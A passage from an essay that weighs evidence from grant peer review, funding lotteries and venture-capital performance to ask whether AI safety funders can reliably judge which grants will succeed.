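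The panels therefore had a little skill, as did Open Philanthropy's forecasters. A funder that makes thousands of grants can benefit from such a weak signal, but a small funder would probably never notice it. A funder would need roughly 1,000 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small, and the Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 in its history.

### How often reviewers agree

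Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers rated 25 real applications. The ratings seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. The correlation between different reviewers' scores for the same application was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14.

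Range restriction matters here too, because all 25 applications had won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from another review program, with both sets covering the full range of quality. Reviewers' agreement was above 0.6 in both sets. Reviewers can evidently agree on which proposals are weak even if they can't agree how to rank the strong ones. Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, concludes that review panels are good at identifying substandard proposals and the very best ones, but tend to choose arbitrarily among those in the upper middle.

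Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports an experiment that measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel reached its own consensus, and another panel might have reached a different one. Agreement among a funder's staff after they discuss a grant is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

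### Whether to trust a lone enthusiast

Open Philanthropy cited one very positive review as a main reason for its larger grant to MIRI in 2017. Some science funders are trying a similar idea, the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. The conference publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers, and authors often publish those papers elsewhere, so Wang could see what happened to them after rejection, which isn't possible in most studies of grants.

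If the conference had accepted 10% more papers by taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores, their citations would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher, on average, than if it had taken those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

This is evidence against giving one enthusiast much weight, but it doesn't settle the question for a funder looking for hits, because a single enormous success barely changes an average citation ranking. Wang also inferred enthusiasm from the scores, whereas a reviewer with only one golden ticket might use it more carefully.

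Some evidence favors individual discretion. NIH staff had funded about 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample as exceptions, despite scores worse than 50, and these grants did better than their scores suggested. Wang also cites a study of ARPA-E, a US energy research agency where program directors choose projects themselves. The directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and this did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

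Funders may not be much better than chance at picking promising topics. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) looked at the 20 topics that appeared in the most grants at each of eight research funders. Depending on the funder, between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics then grew very quickly, compared with 22.3% of topics chosen at random from a list of candidates. The comparison is exploratory, and Gracia's company has developed its own tool for detecting such topics. The funders may also not have been trying to predict which topics would grow.

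Gracia's way of recording predictions could be more useful to AI safety funders. He publishes a digital fingerprint of each list of predictions, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, and keeps the list private until it is time to judge it. Coefficient Giving could do the same with a confidential ranking of its grants, then publish the ranking in 2030 and prove that nobody had rewritten it.

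### What funders have learned from lotteries

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among the rest. According to the 2025 review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funding agency to use this method, in 2013. A lottery can show whether the money made a difference, because the winners and losers are alike except for luck. If the funder also lets a jury choose some projects, it can check whether the jury does better than chance.

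- In New Zealand, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers who had won or lost the lottery for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers behind the study, told HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive on whether funding affected later output.
- The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany chose some projects by jury and others by lottery between 2013 and 2021. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, an article from October 2026, reports no difference between the two groups in standard measures such as publications and patent applications.
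- Another German funder held the lottery before peer review. Applications from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women rose by 23%, according to *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025). The estimated cost was 68% lower than that of ordinary peer review.

The Volkswagen result suggests that a jury adds little when choosing among proposals that are all good enough to fund. It doesn't show that judgment is useless, because experts had already vetted every proposal in the lottery. An AI safety funder could run a similar test on applications close to its funding bar, where its staff are least sure.

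A new selection method can also change who applies, which makes it harder to compare a funder's results before and after the switch. The British Academy now awards small research grants by lottery among the applications that its fellows consider good enough. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, found that applications rose after the lottery was introduced, especially from Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the academy.

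### Why successful investors keep succeeding

Karnofsky used venture capital, or investing in young companies, as a model for hits-based giving. Successful venture capitalists tend to stay successful, unlike most other successful investors.

Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, studied 765 American venture funds, comparing each with the same firm's previous fund. One of the researchers works for a private equity fund and another has consulted for the industry. Moonfare, an investment company, quotes the study's finding that when a firm's previous fund was in the top quarter, its next one was too 45.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The pattern was weaker, though still present, when the researchers used only the results available when the next fund was raising money. Investors deciding whether to back that fund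 have only those early results, and AI safety funders are in much the same position.

Recent work makes this success look less like skill at picking companies. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with random portfolios of the same size, drawn from deals in the same years, industries and regions. It measured success by how much more money a startup raised in its next round. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to do extremely well, and even the best investors did no better than the luckiest random portfolios.

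This comparison also has a range restriction, because the random portfolios contained only startups that investors had already backed. It can't show whether investors choose better than someone picking from every startup that wants money. It also doesn't measure investors' skill at choosing the right industry at the right time.

### How early success brings better deals

*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) examines why some venture firms keep doing well. The 2018 working paper version covers American investments from 1961 to 2008. About one in five led to an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. For each extra IPO among a firm's first ten investments, the IPO rate of its later investments was 1.6 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 8%.

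About half of this advantage disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth. Early success came largely from investing in places and industries where other investors were also doing well. When the successful firms later entered new industries or regions, they were no better than others at choosing promising ones.

Early success did change which deals these firms made. They invested alongside more partners, became better connected, and moved toward later funding rounds, when it is easier to tell which startups will do well. Nanda and colleagues think this happened because founders and other investors wanted to work with firms that had a good record, even if the record was due to luck.

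These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained after the comparison with similar investments. Everything else, including better judgment, accounted for roughly 13% to 22% of the original advantage. These estimates are rough because the data don't show which deals each firm could have made. Moving to later rounds may also have been good judgment, so some of what looks like better access could be skill.

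The venture capital firms showed little sign of learning from experience. When Nanda and colleagues modeled each firm with its own starting point and rate of improvement, experience made almost no difference to performance on average. The firms that started best declined the most and those that started worst improved the most, which is what we would expect if much of the early difference between them was luck.

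Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, tested the effect of reputation more directly. They reconstructed the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of the top 100 venture capitalists, and compared people who barely made the list with people who barely missed it. Making the list led to about 10% more successful investments over the next few years, relative to the average. A magazine ranking is unlikely to improve anyone's judgment, and the investments these people already held did no better. Better access to deals is the most likely explanation, although the reconstruction correctly predicted only about 60% of the Americans on the list.

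Jackson and Strebulaev also think that some investors have lasting skills. Education and work experience predict who succeeds, and investors with five past successes were 47% more likely than average to succeed with their next investment. But the Midas List result suggests that some of this advantage comes from the access to better deals that past success brings.

### Better access or better judgment?

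A similar thing could happen to an AI safety funder. Suppose one of its early grants becomes famous, partly through luck. Talented people start applying there first, and other grantmakers send it their best leads. Its next grants do better, even though its staff are no better at judging applications than before. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving might attract the best applicants even without an early success.

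For an investor, access to good deals is about as useful as good judgment, because both bring profits. For a philanthropic funder, access can be worth much less. Suppose one applicant has a 60% chance of success and three other funders eager to pay, while another has a 20% chance and nobody else to ask. Funding the first does more for the funder's record, but if success would be equally valuable in both cases, funding the second does more good, because the first project would go ahead anyway. A funder could therefore improve its success rate while reducing its counterfactual impact.

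Access does good when it brings in people who would otherwise have done something else. If a funder's reputation persuades a talented engineer to start an AI safety group, the funder deserves some credit, even if anyone could have seen that the application was strong.

Funders could also use Nanda and colleagues' method and compare each grant with other funders' grants in the same research area and year. This would show whether a funder's early interpretability grants did well only because the whole area did well. The funder could then check whether it also did better than others in areas that were new to it. This would be difficult in much of AI safety, because Coefficient Giving makes so many of the grants that there are few others to compare them with.

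### Where the comparison fails

Citations and profits are proxies too. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is right or useful, and an IPO can make investors rich without doing society much good. These studies also count every success as good. By a venture capitalist's standards, OpenAI would be one of the most successful bets in history, but people still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to it did good or harm.

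NIH panels have seen thousands of medical projects succeed or fail, and venture capitalists have seen thousands of startups do the same, while AI safety funders are trying to prevent a single unprecedented event. The panels and investors therefore come closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning good judgment. If even they show only modest skill, AI safety funders should be very cautious about claiming to know which grants reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

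In one way, though, early AI safety funders may have had an easier task. Their applicants probably varied more in quality than the best-rated fifth of NIH proposals, and reviewers agree much more when quality varies widely. A funder in 2017 could have done a lot of good just by rejecting weak applications. As the field grows and more applicants are strong, the same funder's choices could look closer to chance, even if its judgment hasn't gotten worse.
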